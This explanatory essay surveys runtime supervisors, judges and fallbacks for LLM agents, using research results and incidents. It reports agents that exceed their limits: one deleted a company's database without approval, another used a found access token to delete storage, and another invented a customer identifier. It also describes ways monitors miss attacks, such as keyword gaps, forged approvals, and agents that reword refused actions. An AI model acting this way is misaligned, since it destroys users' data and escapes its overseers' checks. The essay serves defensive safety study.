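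The second simulation was an online shop. The agent had to bring a cart below a $50 budget and could remove at most five items before checkout. One cart held seven items worth $469.89. The unsupervised agent removed items costing $68.50, $23.95, $14.47, $34.00 and $209.99, and checked out at $118.98. After the third removal, it could no longer meet the budget, because removing the two most expensive of the four remaining items would still have left a total of $50.99. Every removal had lowered the total, so a monitor that checked only the next step would not have blocked any of them. ReGuard finished this cart at $40.94.

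The shopping test had only eight starting carts. ReGuard succeeded with seven, as did GPT-4o without any special training. The unsupervised Llama models succeeded with four or five. The test shows that the method can work on web pages, but eight carts are too few to give a good estimate of how often it fails.

In the third simulation, ReGuard could only advise a driver, played by another language model. The team gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, so the test measured whether it could get the driver to act. When ReGuard gave advice only in danger, a cooperative driver's success rate rose from 44.9 to 64.2 percent. The rate for a driver who followed advice only if it seemed urgent rose from 26.4 to 41.6 percent. That driver still failed in 57.1 percent of runs, so a fallback that relies on someone else to act can fail even when its advice is correct.

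None of this is a proof, because the network estimates *Q* from simulated experience and nobody has shown that the estimate is right in every state. In the driving test, the monitor flagged only 56 percent of the actions after which the fallback failed to recover, because it overestimated what the fallback could do. Training the monitor and the fallback together solves the timing problem but gives them a common fault. If the network overrates a manoeuvre, the monitor waits because the manoeuvre seems available, and the fallback then attempts it.

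The formula for *Q* also averages over what the agent may observe next, while a proof has to cover the worst case. If an action leads to a smallest margin of 2 metres nine times out of ten, and of −5 metres otherwise, the average is 1.3 metres, so the monitor would allow the action despite a one-in-ten chance of a crash.

Pandya and colleagues also note that training needs a simulator that reliably indicates whether harm occurred, and that the guardrail works only for the rule it was trained on. A learned recovery policy could still supply the plans in a Black-Box Simplex design, whose safety doesn't depend on those plans being correct.

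### A person as the fallback

Asking a person also means stopping the agent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which an agent that escalates a decision stays suspended until somebody responds. The job therefore has to be safe to pause for as long as the response takes.

People can take hours to stop an agent. Pistillo and colleagues, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, cite an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. A monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If the shop had the same response times and its agent went wrong at the start of the freeze, a reviewer would begin at about minute 18, with two minutes left to understand the problem and start the rollback.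 If the reviewer then took as long as OpenAI's staff, orders would stay frozen more than two hours past the limit.

People also respond more slowly when many agents need them at once. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who blamed the San Francisco delays on an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at the same time. Pistillo and colleagues report that staff at Anthropic review about 50 records of agent activity a week. They calculate that an incident with 5,000 alerts would take years to clear at that rate, though staff could presumably work faster in an emergency. A fallback that serves many agents needs enough capacity to handle a fault that affects all of them at once.

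A quick answer may provide little protection if the person approves by habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which Anthropic had secretly replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and real users may be more careful than the testers, who had no code of their own at risk. But the decline within sessions suggests that repetition itself reduces attention.

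Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, got better results from people without software backgrounds. Each participant supervised 18 actions in a simulated day, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who decided on each action separately let through 96 of 238 such actions, or 40 percent. They took 142 seconds for the 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each. They probably did better than Anthropic's testers partly because more than a third of the actions were bad, which gave them a reason to keep reading the requests.

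Yan also let some participants set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. As a result, most decisions came back to them later, and they approved most of the excessive actions. The group with standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less than the group without them.

The request may also leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions went through automatically, for instance because users had turned approval off to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?*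 recommends that permission requests show whether the user could recover from the action.

The agent may influence even an attentive person. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which researchers covertly assigned each participant's AI agent to favour one option. Participants chose that option 86 percent of the time. If the shop's owner relies on the agent's summary to decide, any mistake in the summary carries over into the decision. The supervisor should therefore send the owner measurements it has taken itself, such as the number of records in each database.

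People, like scripts, can recover only from some states. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. When a request was beyond the AI's abilities, human staff could generally make up for it, although the chats took 40.8 percent longer than comparable chats that people handled from the start. Staff were much less effective once the customer's mood had worsened, and they did better when they stepped in on their own initiative before the software called them. A supervisor that uses a person as the fallback therefore needs a condition that makes it switch early, as it would if the fallback were brakes.

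This evidence favours asking people few questions, at moments when waiting is safe. Anthropic's users rejected 3 percent of requests to run individual commands but 39 percent of the plans the agent submitted for approval. A plan gives people more to disagree with, so the higher rate doesn't prove that they catch more dangers, but it does show that they don't approve plans by reflex. The shop's owner could review the plan before the freeze and approve the deletion of the original days later, but during the freeze the script is the better fallback.

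The owner could also measure how reliable people are. Pistillo and colleagues note that American airport security adds images of fake weapons to screeners' X-ray displays to measure how many the screeners spot, and they propose similar tests for the people who review AI agents. Such tests give a success rate, which designers can use in a probabilistic guarantee but not in a proof.

### Domains with a verified fallback

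In some technical fields, engineers already have a trusted component that can overrule a learned one. GURU, from the company MSBAI, automates engineering and operations work, such as simulating airflow around aircraft. Grosvenor and colleagues describe it as Simplex applied across many components. Learned models propose actions, and a rules engine checks each important action against hard limits. The final authority is a validated tool, such as a physics solver, a program that predicts orbits, or an algorithm that keeps aircraft apart. Language models only translate users' requests into a structured format and help people review evidence.

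When an action breaks a rule, the rules engine can block it, lower its priority, start a defined fallback or call a person, depending on how serious the violation is. Each learned component is also designed to hand over to a validated fallback if its input is unlike its training data or its estimate is too uncertain. In an earlier version of the software, disabling the rules engine reduced a measure of simulation-grid quality from 98 to 85 percent across 312 aircraft surfaces. This is evidence that the rules improve the grids, but it does not show whether a fallback would work in an emergency.

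A trusted checker doesn't always provide a safe fallback. In airflow simulation, the solver can reject a bad result and safely do nothing, because nobody has built the aircraft yet. GURU's planned reactor controller would reject any command to the control drums, which regulate the nuclear reaction, if the predicted temperature were too high. But rejecting a command leaves the drums where they are, which protects the reactor only if that position is safe. Otherwise, the controller needs a fallback that moves them. Grosvenor and colleagues say that several parts of the reactor application are still research targets.

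These fields have stable physical laws, states that a limited set of measurements can describe, and tools that specialists have tested over many years. A database job has something similar on a small scale, because database software can group several changes into a *transaction* and cancel all of them if one fails. This fallback is mature for changes inside one database, but it can't reopen the shop or recall an email.

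### Keeping the rules and losing the job

A fallback can follow every safety rule and still make the task fail. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) study driving commands that cause no collision but skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use up the fuel. Their supervisor simulates each command several steps ahead and rejects it if the car would become unsafe or could no longer complete its mission. The fallback then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

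They tested this in a simple highway simulation with deliberately faulty commands, using 108 runs per method. Without a supervisor, the car completed 44 percent of its missions. A Simplex supervisor that checked only driving safety also achieved 44 percent and detected none of the mission faults, because Simplex enforces only the rules it is given. Adding the mission to the check raised the success rate to 73 percent. Looking further ahead helped here too. The success rate was 52 percent with one step of look-ahead, 54 percent with two, 72 percent with four and 73 percent with eight.

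In all 30 remaining failures, the supervisor had activated the fallback, but it was not enough. Twenty-four involved a failure of basic driving safety, often in dense traffic, where slowing down in the same lane may not help. In nine, the supervisor had detected the mission fault late or not at all. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the system mainly needs stronger recovery and the ability to plan a new route.

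In the database job, a rollback follows all three rules but abandons the move, and the agent can usually try again the next night. But suppose the contract for the old server ends at midnight and the supervisor starts a rollback at 11 p.m. The shop reopens on the old server within ten minutes, then at midnight loses that server and any customer records stored only there. The rollback is not a safe fallback that night, and the supervisor can detect this only if its model includes the contract's end date.

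## What the supervisor sees and predicts, and how often it is wrong

A contract's end date is at least a definite fact that somebody could give the supervisor. The F-16's collision-avoidance system also relied on definite facts, such as height and speed, which instruments measure within a known error. The shop's supervisor can read the clock and count the records in each database, but no instrument measures whether an email is true, whether a message contains private data, or whether a script will destroy something valuable. These questions require judgement, which can be wrong even when all the information is available.

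In an example from *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, an agent has to free disk space on a server whose backup volume is 95 percent full. It finds a folder called "active", which holds the database's only active restore points. The agent interprets the name as "backups still being written" and proposes to delete the contents. A check of permissions and syntax would approve the command, because the agent has permission to delete files and the command is well formed. To block it, the supervisor needs information about what "active" means on that server.

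Engineers can sometimes replace a judgement with a measurement. The shop's supervisor could allow only one owner-approved text for emails about the move, and release it only after the databases match, instead of judging whether an email is true. This works for announcements the owner can foresee, but not for replies to customers' questions.

### Three faults that a proof does not cover

A proof about the supervisor's code doesn't protect against three faults:

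- **Missing state.** The supervisor lacks a fact that matters. If a separate program keeps adding loyalty points to customer records during the freeze, and the supervisor has no information about that program, it may approve a copy that is already out of date.
- **A wrong model of consequences.** The supervisor has the facts but predicts the wrong result. Deleting a duplicate customer entry may also delete that customer's orders, because many databases can be set to remove linked records automatically.
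- **A wrong judgement.** The supervisor has to classify something and gets it wrong, for example by classifying a false email as true.

Better access to the systems can give the supervisor state it was missing, but it won't correct a wrong model. Engineers can estimate how often a judge errs by testing it on labelled examples, but the test data may contain no sign of a fact that nobody recorded.

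### What the record has to contain

In runtime verification, software checks a system's record of events against rules written in formal logic. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to recorded runs from three public test collections, without running any agents. Each of the paper's five general rules requires approval before one class of risky action, such as deletions, payments or exports.

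One collection was AgentDojo, a benchmark in which some of the text an agent reads contains an attacker's instructions. The rules flagged 70.1 percent of the 1,931 successful attacks on agents using GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3 percent of the harmless runs overall and 79.2 percent of the harmless runs in the banking tasks. These figures measure how often a supervisor would have intervened. Nobody reran the agents with the flagged actions blocked, so we don't know how many tasks would have failed.

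The main cause was missing state. AgentDojo's users give one instruction at the start and the agent then works alone, so no run contains an approval, and a rule that requires approval before a payment flags every payment. None of the three collections has real timestamps, so nobody could use them to test a rule like the shop's 30-minute limit.

The logic software itself worked correctly. On a second collection, STAC, four monitors, one of which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347 of 483 attacks. All four missed the other 136, which ended in actions outside the five classes, such as calendar changes.

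Classification errors also affected the results. The team sorted tools into classes by looking for keywords in their names. One keyword for approvals, "ack" (short for "acknowledge"), also matched the names of tools for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6 to 70.1 percent.

More informative records made better rules possible, such as one that flags a payment only if the recipient has not appeared in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every payment, this rule reduced the share of harmless banking runs flagged from 44 to 24 percent, but it also reduced detection of attacks from 79.2 to 70.0 percent. This comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but in a larger set of 700, covering many models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms. To make the rule trustworthy, the team counts a recipient as known only if a lookup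 that the agent actually made returned the name.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event record contain twelve fields: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, state before, state after, and the level of trust in the source. But the approval field is useless if the user never has a chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, the agent has to ask before changing a booking or an order, and 52.5 percent of 1,980 recorded runs contain an approval before the change.

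Judgement is still needed even when the record is complete. In the third collection, R-Judge, many of the unsafe runs involve leaked private information, misinformation or bad advice. The rules flagged 23.6 percent of its unsafe runs and 16.3 percent of its safe ones, so a flag was only weak evidence that a run was unsafe.

A companion study, *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026), put a supervisor between a simulated agent and its tools. In one scenario, an aircraft flies under the protective medical emblem and may therefore carry only medical goods. The agent obtains the emblem, plans a lawful route across the front line, and amends the cargo list. The cargo field still reads "cargo", but a free-text note mentions ammunition. The supervisor has to combine location, history and text to detect that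 crossing the line would now break the rule.

In each of two military settings, all nine test attacks succeeded without the supervisor and none succeeded with it. The supervisor refused none of the harmless runs, and about four in five episodes with a refusal still ended acceptably. But the same team wrote both the rules and the scenarios. The text check used a fixed list of words, so a note that described ammunition in words not on the list could pass. The team also found that three tools could put records in a restricted place without triggering the location check, and that a forged approval satisfied a rule that required a real one.

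### Missed violations and false blocks

When a rule depends on the meaning of a text, the supervisor usually relies on a second model as a judge. The judge gives each proposed action a risk score, and the supervisor blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed violations but increases false blocks. Suppose a tenth of violations and a third of harmless actions score in the same middle range. The designer can block everything in that range and stop a third of the harmless actions, or allow it and miss a tenth of the violations.

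Ray's theorem on enforceable rules assumed a judge that never errs, but Ray also works out how accurate a fallible judge can be. For any given information, there is a lowest possible rate of false blocks at each rate of missed violations. The best method ranks actions by how much more likely the evidence would be if the action were a violation than if it were harmless. No combination of judges using the same information can beat this limit, but additional information can lower it.

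A supervisor needs both the relevant information and a judge that can use it. Ray compared judges on 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction for one call came from the user and the instruction for the other came from an untrusted source. A judge that reads only the call can't do better than chance, which is 50 percent. When the judges also received the source, and counting ties as half, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorized call the higher score in 96.7 percent of pairs. A model with 3 billion parameters did so in 56.1 percent, and one with half a billion in 50 percent.

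A judge's error rates also depend on the rule. Llama Guard 3, a safety filter designed for harmful content, detected 85 percent of the violations in Ray's small test set but only 54 percent of those in AgentDojo. It blocked about a tenth of the harmless actions in both. A designer therefore has to measure the error rates for the specific rule.

### Small errors over a long job

A judge that misses few violations can still let one through during a long job. If 1 percent of an agent's proposals break a rule and the judge misses 5 percent of those, the chance of a violation at any one step is 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in *H* steps is

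1 − (1 − 0.0005)^*H*.

If 1 percent of proposals are violations and the judge has an independent 5 percent chance of missing each one, the chance that it misses at least one in a 1,000-step job is about 39 percent. To lower that chance to 1 percent, the judge would have to miss only about 1 violation in 1,000. If it also blocks 10 percent of harmless proposals, it interrupts the same job unnecessarily about 99 times.

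Steps in a real job are rarely independent. An agent that misunderstands its instructions may propose the same bad action repeatedly, and the judge may make the same mistake each time. The chance of at least one violation can therefore be lower than 39 percent or somewhat higher, but it can't exceed 50 percent, the sum of the chances at the individual steps. An agent that rewords a forbidden action after each refusal is a particular danger. If every version has a 5 percent chance of getting through, ten attempts give it a 40 percent chance.

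### Calibration and its assumption

*Conformal calibration* is a way to choose a threshold with a guaranteed limit on missed violations. Suppose engineers have 99 known violations and want to miss at most 5 percent of new ones. They sort the judge's scores for the 99 and set the threshold at the fifth-lowest. A new violation gets through only if its score falls below the threshold, which puts it among the five lowest of the 100 scores. If its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, the chance of this is 5 percent. The limit holds even if the judge is bad, but a bad judge leads to a low threshold and many false blocks.

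With only 18 known violations, even a threshold at the lowest score would allow a miss rate of 1 in 19, which is more than 5 percent, so the only rule that meets the target is to block everything. Long jobs need far more examples. To keep the chance of any violation in 1,000 steps below 5 percent, Ray's basic method divides the 5 percent by 1,000. Engineers then need at least 19,999 known violations before the threshold can allow anything. They can avoid the division by calibrating on complete jobs instead of single steps.

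Ray calibrated 23 judges on 132 short instructions from AgentDojo, of which 35 were violations. Each calibration used half of the instructions, including 17 or 18 violations. At a target miss rate of 5 percent, all 23 judges blocked everything because there were too few examples. At 10 percent, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 missed 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of harmless instructions. At 20 percent, it missed 13.8 percent of violations, but the margin of error extended to 26.4 percent, so the test did not confirm that it met the target.

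The judges in this test read only the instructions, not the agent's earlier steps. In a smaller test on 60 tool calls, a model with 7 billion parameters met the 10 percent target while blocking only 3 percent of harmless calls. The share of harmless calls blocked at a given level of safety therefore varies greatly between tasks, and these results don't show that every judge has to block most of an agent's work.

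The guarantee also depends on *exchangeability*, which means that a new violation is like another draw from the same shuffled pile as the known ones, so its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in their ranking. If the shop's engineers calibrated on invented examples, the false emails that actually occur might be subtler and get lower scores. Text written to mislead the judge also breaks the assumption, because it makes violations look less risky than the calibration examples.

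Replacing the agent's language model can also break exchangeability, since the new model may make different mistakes. One of the main attractions of a supervisor is that engineers can replace the policy without repeating the safety argument. They still can for rules about clocks and record counts, but for rules that depend on a calibrated judge, they need new examples from the new model.

### Blocking changes what the agent does next

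Ray also tested gates on a running agent, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, in four AgentDojo settings. Each row of the table covers 949 episodes. The two judges used different thresholds, so comparing them doesn't show which model is better.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
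| 3-billion-parameter judge | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4. Much of this reduction may come from how many calls it blocked. If each attack depended on one call and the agent never retried, a gate that blocked 78 percent of calls at random would let about 10 of the 45 attacks through. The reduction from the lighter gate could be due to chance.

The drawback of gating was clearest in the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate. The stricter gate still blocked 85 percent of calls, and task completion fell from 26.4 to 16.3 percent.

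When Ray repeated 389 episodes with and without the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, but 5 succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. After a refusal, the agent takes a different path, which can lead to a violation that would not otherwise have happened.

Logs from unsupervised runs can't show how safe an agent will be under supervision. Ray proves this with two imaginary agents that behave identically when nobody intervenes and get identical scores from the judge. When the gate blocks the first action, one agent stops and the other proposes a new violation. Logs without blocks contain no trace of this difference, and no statistical method can recover it, so designers have to run the agent with the gate in place.

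A gate can use its own past refusals as evidence about later proposals. In a two-step model by Ray, the second proposal always gets the same risk score, but it is a violation 60 percent of the time if the gate blocked a high-scoring first proposal and 2 percent of the time if it blocked a low-scoring one. With total risk limited to 5 percent, the best gate that remembers the first score blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per episode, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that uses only the current score and the step number.

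### Where the 94 percent figure comes from

Safe completion rates were mostly below 5 percent, even with 94 percent of unsafe actions blocked. In their review, Dantas and colleagues attribute this to unsafe detours. The finding comes from a single study that nobody has replicated.

That study is *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), and its tables suggest a different interpretation. The team ran 2,970 episodes of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks with two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In one design, the model called tools directly. In another, the same model also acted as planner and verifier. The verifier had the safety rules in its instructions and could reject a call up to three times. The rules required the agent to check the customer's identity, get consent before irreversible changes, and use only identifiers it had received.

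| Model and tasks | Completed without verifier | Completed safely without verifier | Completed with verifier | Completed safely with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was already close to zero without any blocking, so the verifier did not cause the low rate. It failed to make the unsafe agents safe, although it helped a little with GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks.

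The figure of 94.1 percent is the share of rule-breaking proposals that the verifier stopped with GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, but it probably covers a narrower class of violations than the team's later audit. The audit found invented or unsupported identifiers in 93.7 percent of that model's retail episodes, yet the table of interventions lists only 157 for the 345 episodes with the rule-based verifier.

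In one example without a verifier, a customer hesitated to give identifying details, and the agent looked up "John Doe" with an invented postcode. The test system accepted this, and the episode counted as a success. A verifier can't determine from such a call alone whether the name is real. When a verifier was used, it was also the same model as the agent, so the two were likely to miss the same errors.

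Another weakness of the experiment was that the software carried out a proposal after three rejections even if it still broke a rule. This happened in only 28 episodes, and counting them as failures changed no success rate by more than 0.3 percentage points. Sah and colleagues report that in nearly 85 percent of interventions, the agent didn't find a safe alternative after a rejection. The verifier also at least doubled the amount of text the models had to process.

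The results show that detecting a bad action is not enough if the agent can't find a good one. They may not apply to every agent, since larger models may recover better, and Nguyen's agents, which worked with a symbolic checker, did much better on other tasks. Sah and colleagues' remedy is to reject any identifier that doesn't appear in an earlier tool result, which means searching the record instead of judging whether a name seems genuine.

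### Three layers and shared errors

One response to an unreliable check is to add more checks. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* proposes a separate check for each of three requirements. Before the job, a *user layer* checks that the plan matches the user's intentions and the rules. An *operational layer* then checks that the system is approved to work in the situation. During the job, a *functional layer* controls how the system carries out each action. Each layer's guarantee holds with some probability and serves as an assumption for the next layer.

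The paper argues that at least three layers are needed because the necessary information becomes available at three different times. In the shop, the supervisor can check the plan before the freeze, the state of the copy before the switch, and the progress of the switch only while it is running. But under this argument, a single program that performs all three checks counts as three hidden layers. The argument therefore supports checking at different times more strongly than any particular number of components.

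The system is safe only if all three guarantees hold, so the probabilities of success multiply. The paper's example is a care robot whose layers succeed with probabilities of 95, 90 and 92 percent. These numbers are illustrations, not measurements. The overall result depends on how far the failures coincide:

| Assumption about failures | Probability that all three guarantees hold |
|---|---|
| No two layers ever fail together | 77.0% |
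| Failures are independent | 78.7% |
| Earlier checks remove cases that later layers would get wrong | 85.7% |
| Failures coincide as much as possible | 90.0% |

The paper gets 85.7 percent by multiplying 95 percent by 94 and 96 percent, its assumed success rates for the later layers on cases that passed the earlier checks. Even at that rate, about one job in seven would fail. If jobs were independent, the chance of ten safe jobs in a row would be about 21 percent. One weak layer also limits the whole system. If the operational layer's rate drops to 75 percent, the guaranteed minimum falls from 77 to 62 percent, and raising both other layers to 99 percent brings it back only to 73 percent.

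Shared errors improve the overall figure here, because more overlap between failures means that fewer jobs contain any failure, provided each layer's failure rate stays the same. The paper makes this point in its main text but warns in an appendix that shared failures increase the true risk. Both can be right, because a fault in a language model that all layers rely on may raise every layer's failure rate, and this can outweigh the benefit of overlap.

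One of the paper's formulas has an error that matters for safety. The formula starts from the worst case and adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. The paper presents the result as a minimum, but it is a maximum, because the formula adds too much for cases in which all three layers fail. In the paper's example, the supposed minimum is 83.0 percent, while the exact value from the same numbers is 82.6 percent.

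The probabilities are also hard to estimate. The steps in an agent's run depend on one another, so standard statistical methods don't apply directly. According to the paper, engineers must also re-estimate everything whenever the language model changes. It describes its bounds as a target for certification, not as certificates that designers can use yet.

Shared errors have the opposite effect when several monitors check the same requirement, because a violation gets through only if all of them miss it. Suppose three validators each approve 18.5 percent of unsafe changes. If their errors are independent, the probabilities multiply, and all three approve only 0.6 percent. If they always make the same mistakes, all three approve 18.5 percent, the same as one validator alone.

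*Semantic Quorum Assurance* uses validators from different model families for this reason. It also gives them different roles, such as security auditor and database administrator, and lets some of them veto a change. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, it assumes that models from the same family could make all the same errors. In tests based on 500 invented infrastructure scenarios, a single validator approved 18.5 percent of unsafe changes and the group approved 0.3 percent. These rates exclude ambiguous scenarios, where validators are most likely to need good judgement. The typical delay was 1.5 to 4.1 seconds.

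Validators from different model families may still have been trained on much of the same text, and they all read the same evidence from the agent. If that evidence omits the 400 missing customer records, a unanimous vote to delete the original does not protect those records. A program that compares the databases directly is a better second check.

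## Irreversible actions and the limits of undo

When a supervisor lets a bad action through, somebody may still be able to undo it, but many of the things software agents do are irreversible. This doesn't by itself refute the Simplex design or set software agents apart from aircraft. A crash is also irreversible, and the F-16's collision-avoidance system exists to prevent crashes.

The guarantee fails when no recoverable state lies between the supervisor's check and the harm. A car heading for a wall passes through many recoverable states, but a single shell command can destroy a healthy database. Undo can add a recoverable state between the command and the loss. Suppose a server hides a deleted database immediately but erases it only after 48 hours, and the agent cannot shorten the wait. The database can then be restored during those two days.

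The timing rule from SOTER then applies again. If the supervisor checks every 12 hours, it may take 12 hours to find the deletion, and the fallback may take another 12 to start. That leaves 24 hours for the restoration.

Not every irreversible action needs an undo. Once the shop's copy has passed the comparison, for example, the agent can safely delete the original.

### A deletion with two routes

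In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor took nine seconds to erase the database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. According to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), Cursor was running the model Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task when it tried to fix a problem by wiping the data without anyone's approval. The outage lasted more than 30 hours.

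Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account of how an AI agent deleted a customer's database that the company hosted. The agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, and the agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but when a program sent the same request directly to Railway's servers, the volume was deleted immediately, with no undo. An engineer who knew only the website could have set up a supervisor to treat the action as reversible.

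Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that PocketOS also lost its latest backups, because they were on the same volume. The founder, Jer Crane, said the most recent recoverable backup was three months old. Railway eventually restored the data from copies kept elsewhere in case of disasters such as hardware failure. It then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions by programs, and now delays backup deletions as well.

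PocketOS could not have counted on this rescue. When another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that such a deletion was immediate and permanent. A third customer, who had deleted data from inside a database, later asked for the same help as PocketOS. Railway answered in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that this was a very different case, because its snapshot protects against the deletion of a whole volume. The chance of recovery therefore depended on details that the agent's command did not contain.

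### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* classifies actions by what it would take to undo them. The classification covers only changes to the outside world, not changes to the agent's own memory, which software can always cut back to an earlier point.

| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | The action leaves the world unchanged | Reading a file |
| Reversible | Another action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete |
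| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but another action leads to an acceptable state | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee |
| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive | Deleting unique data without a backup |

The paper's name for the no-effect class is "idempotent", and its formula requires that doing the action twice has the same result as doing it once. Deleting a file also satisfies that formula. Only the accompanying text, which requires that the world stay unchanged, excludes deletion from the harmless class.

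The paper considers a user who changes the instructions during a job, so that some completed actions conflict with the new ones. Under its cost proposition, an action with no effect has zero cost to undo, a reversible action has the cost of its inverse, and a compensable action has a positive cost that no algorithm can avoid. If a conflicting action is irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instructions.

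The proof relies on the definitions alone, and most of the proposition follows from them, with exceptions in the last two classes. The definition of a compensable action doesn't mention cost, so the positive cost is an extra assumption. The irreversible class includes actions that somebody could remedy at a prohibitive cost, and for these the new instructions are very costly to satisfy but not impossible.

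A corollary makes a stronger claim, which is wrong as stated. It implies that if 40 percent of an agent's tools are compensable or irreversible, at least 40 percent of its actions on average have unavoidable costs. But an agent may use some tools far more often than others, for example by reading 99 files for every email it sends.

The practical advice is still sound. If the actions cause the loss, engineers can reduce it by changing the tools, for example by adding a cancellation function or moving an irreversible step later. The paper also tested a rollback rule in 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3. An agent that went back only to the earliest conflicting action did about as well as one that restarted from scratch, and it wasted 14.6 times fewer completed steps. The tools in this test were simulated and labeled with the correct class, but real tools don't come with such labels.

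### Sagas and other ancestors

The idea of compensation comes from databases. In the strictest form of transaction, the database hides changes from other users until all of them are complete. This is impractical for a job that lasts hours, because other users may have to wait. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) traces the compensation methods of today's agents to the *saga*, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in 1987. A saga divides a long job into short transactions and gives each one a compensating transaction. If a step fails, the software runs the compensating transactions for the completed steps in reverse order.

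The order in which actions are undone matters. Suppose an agent renames file A to B and then B to C. A rollback that starts with the first rename fails, because no file is called B any more. The rollback algorithm printed in *Revisable by Design* undoes actions in their original order, so it would fail on this example.

Unlike an ordinary transaction, a saga also lets other people see and use the result of each step before the whole job is finished. If a saga reserves the last hotel room and cancels the reservation an hour later, the room is free again, but another guest may already have booked elsewhere.

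Waghmare and Sufi mention two related lines of work in machine learning. In 2017, Eysenbach and colleagues trained agents with a reset policy, which keeps them from entering states that they can't reliably leave. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalizes an agent for reducing the range of states it can still reach. The reset policy is in effect a learned fallback, whereas the reachability penalty doesn't involve one.

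### Classifying real tools

Waghmare and Sufi apply similar classes to tools that agents already use, and add one for actions that are *hard to recover* from, where recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort. In hindsight, the PocketOS deletion fits this class. A full copy of the data existed, but only Railway could restore it, so the deletion did not meet the requirement that the agent be able to write the earlier state back without another person's help.

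Their registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to tools.

| Class | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 333 | 62.1% |
| Restorable | 31 | 5.8% |
| Compensable | 18 | 3.4% |
| Hard to recover | 39 | 7.3% |
| Irreversible | 115 | 21.5% |

Of the 203 tools that change something, more than half make irreversible changes, and only about 15 percent allow the earlier state to be restored exactly. These are counts of available tools, so they don't show how often agents take irreversible actions.

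The labels are also uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi drafted them with the help of AI, and Sufi then rated 148 tools from a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested. These ratings matched the registry for only 75 tools and put 67 of the other 73 in a less reversible class. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry calls restorable, but Sufi gave only two tools that rating. Many disagreements were about whether an outsider might see the change and who would carry out the recovery.

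The match rate of about 51 percent doesn't measure the accuracy of the whole registry, because the review was not independent and the sample deliberately included many tools from the rare classes. Still, the mismatches show that a "restorable" label can easily rest on an unchecked assumption.

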